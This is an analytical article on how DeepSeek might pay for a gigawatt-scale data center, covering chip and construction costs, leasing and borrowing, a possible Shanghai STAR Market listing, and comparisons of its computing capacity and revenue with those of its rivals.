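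Salaries are a small expense by comparison. DeepSeek reportedly plans to at least double its staff. 华尔街见闻 put the headcount at about 300 in September, when a single team was advertising 150 new jobs. If 600 employees cost an average of 2 million yuan each per year, the annual payroll would be 1.2 billion yuan, which would buy fewer than 5,000 Huawei cards.

### How DeepSeek could close the gap

DeepSeek might have 100 to 200 megawatts of IT power at Ulanqab in early 2028, which would cost 25 to 50 billion yuan. Building slowly, in phases, gives it time to see how much demand grows and lets it fill later halls with better chips. If the price per watt stays flat, as Epoch AI has found so far, a later megawatt would cost about as much as an early one but provide more computing power. However, DeepSeek would have to start replacing the first chips around 2030 or 2031, perhaps before it had finished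 the site.

Leasing would spread the cost over more years, and DeepSeek already plans to lease some capacity. Renting buildings would remove the 48 billion yuan for construction, about a fifth of the total. Landlords could also supply the servers, but they would want to recover the cost of chips that lose value quickly. DeepSeek would then need a steady income to pay the rent.

Borrowing is common elsewhere in the industry. *AI data centers*, a research page from Epoch AI, summarizes a June analysis that found five large American technology companies were on course to invest more than the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. An August study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to its growth. DeepSeek would be a riskier borrower because it has much less revenue, and a lender could not recover much by selling three-year-old Huawei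 cards. No known report describes a large loan to the company.

Local support through the direct supply of wind and solar electricity could save a gigawatt site nearly 500 million yuan a year, enough for about 2,000 Huawei cards. That is less help than headlines about cheap power suggest. State investors have already put far more into DeepSeek, about 28 billion yuan in the second round, and could invest again.

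### The Shanghai listing

DeepSeek's largest likely source of new money is a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's section for technology companies. In July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to apply in 2026 and list in 2027. 信報's *DeepSeek據報已籌備A股IPO 最快今年申請上市* (2026), which relays the report, adds that the timing could change and that the listing's success would depend on the market and the company's results.

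DeepSeek doesn't need to make a profit before listing on the Shanghai exchange. According to 字母榜, guidelines the exchange published on June 17 open a route to listing for developers of large AI models with important technology of their own. An applicant must have at least one model in large-scale use and disclose figures such as its number of users and how often they call its models.

Reuters reported on September 9 that DeepSeek had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The same day, the financial news site 金融界 relayed a report that CITIC had begun examining DeepSeek's business and accounts but the two had not signed a formal tutoring agreement. In tutoring, a bank prepares a company and its managers for the duties that come with being listed. It normally takes at least three months,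 so DeepSeek would have had to sign soon afterwards to apply for a listing by the end of December. 字母榜 had already given early 2027 as a possible date, depending on when the financial statements were ready.

In September, DeepSeek also appointed Yan Wentao (严文韬), a former partner at the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, as chief financial officer. 虎嗅网 reports that he is responsible for the listing. The latest news, from October 23, is TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report that still called the listing "potential." As of early December, there was no known report that DeepSeek had applied to list.

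If DeepSeek sold new shares worth a tenth of the company at October's valuation, it would raise about 60 billion yuan. 华尔街见闻 quotes an unnamed market insider who expects a market value of 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after the listing. At the low end, a tenth would be worth 150 billion, more than enough to pay for the rest of the gigawatt. But investors may pay less. 中国新闻周刊's *1000亿，“砸”向梁文锋* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares fell below their issue price for the first time on October 22, the day DeepSeek closed its second round. In July, by contrast, shares in ChangXin Memory Technologies rose 466 percent on their first day in Shanghai. A similar jump would benefit DeepSeek's shareholders but wouldn't add to the money it raised, because the company would receive only the issue price.

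### How far behind its competitors DeepSeek is

OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to DoNews's summary of Bloomberg's October report. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) cites August reports that put annualized revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. DeepSeek has raised about a fifth as much money as either company and has less than a fortieth of the revenue. Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for computing with profits from their other businesses.

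Computing capacity is harder to compare because companies rarely publish totals. The table therefore compares DeepSeek's capacity and plans with individual sites. Capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chips in May 2026, by Liang's account | about 20,000 |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site | about 32,000 |
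| DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs | about 80,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| VNET's Ulanqab site, possibly used by ByteDance | 123,000 |
| A gigawatt of 950DTs | about 320,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee | about 1.2 million |

The Alibaba figure comes from Globaia's published copy of Epoch AI's data, which lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20s at the site. The H20, made for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's calculation speed but faster memory, so the table understates its value for inference. Epoch AI describes ByteDance's use of the VNET site as speculative. The Colossus 2 figure follows from Epoch AI's finding that Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

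DeepSeek's planned chips would give it about as much capacity as Huawei has at Horinger now. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 147 megawatts of total power, roughly what DeepSeek might have at Ulanqab in early 2028. The American projects are also growing. In July, Bloomberg compared DeepSeek's planned gigawatt with American projects of 3 and 5 gigawatts, according to 凤凰网科技. Zhipu is also planning a gigawatt of capacity, using only domestic chips.

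### Does DeepSeek need a gigawatt?

DeepSeek's present business could run on a small part of a gigawatt data center. At $1 billion of annualized revenue and a company-wide margin of 44.6 percent, its direct costs would be about 3.7 billion yuan a year. A gigawatt would cost more than 70 billion yuan a year, including new chips every three years, electricity and a share of the buildings. By this rough measure, serving its users takes about 5 percent of a gigawatt, or 50 megawatts. The August price rise probably increased the margin, which would make the share smaller.

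虎嗅网 reports that an October update of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability than Haiku 5.5, a small model Anthropic had released ten days earlier. This result supports the view that DeepSeek can compete with much less computing than its rivals. Liang said in 2024 that spending more does not necessarily produce more innovation, and that if it did, large companies would have all the innovation.

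Zhang Xiaorong, the head of a Chinese technology research institute, told 中国新闻周刊 that efficiency improves DeepSeek's earnings on each task but cannot yet make up for its rivals' larger funds and computing capacity. A company's computing capacity still limits how many users it can serve.

The limit is most serious in research. DeepSeek publishes many of its efficiency methods, so a competitor with fifty times as many chips can use them to train a larger model or run more experiments. Despite the efficiency of DeepSeek's models, Liang blamed the lag behind American developers on a shortage of computing power.

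字母榜 reports that DeepSeek's managers told prospective investors in July that they would keep concentrating on advanced research rather than short-term commercial projects. That focus gives DeepSeek more use for the full gigawatt but makes it harder to pay for from sales. If the company mainly sold cheap, efficient models instead, 150 billion yuan could last for years.
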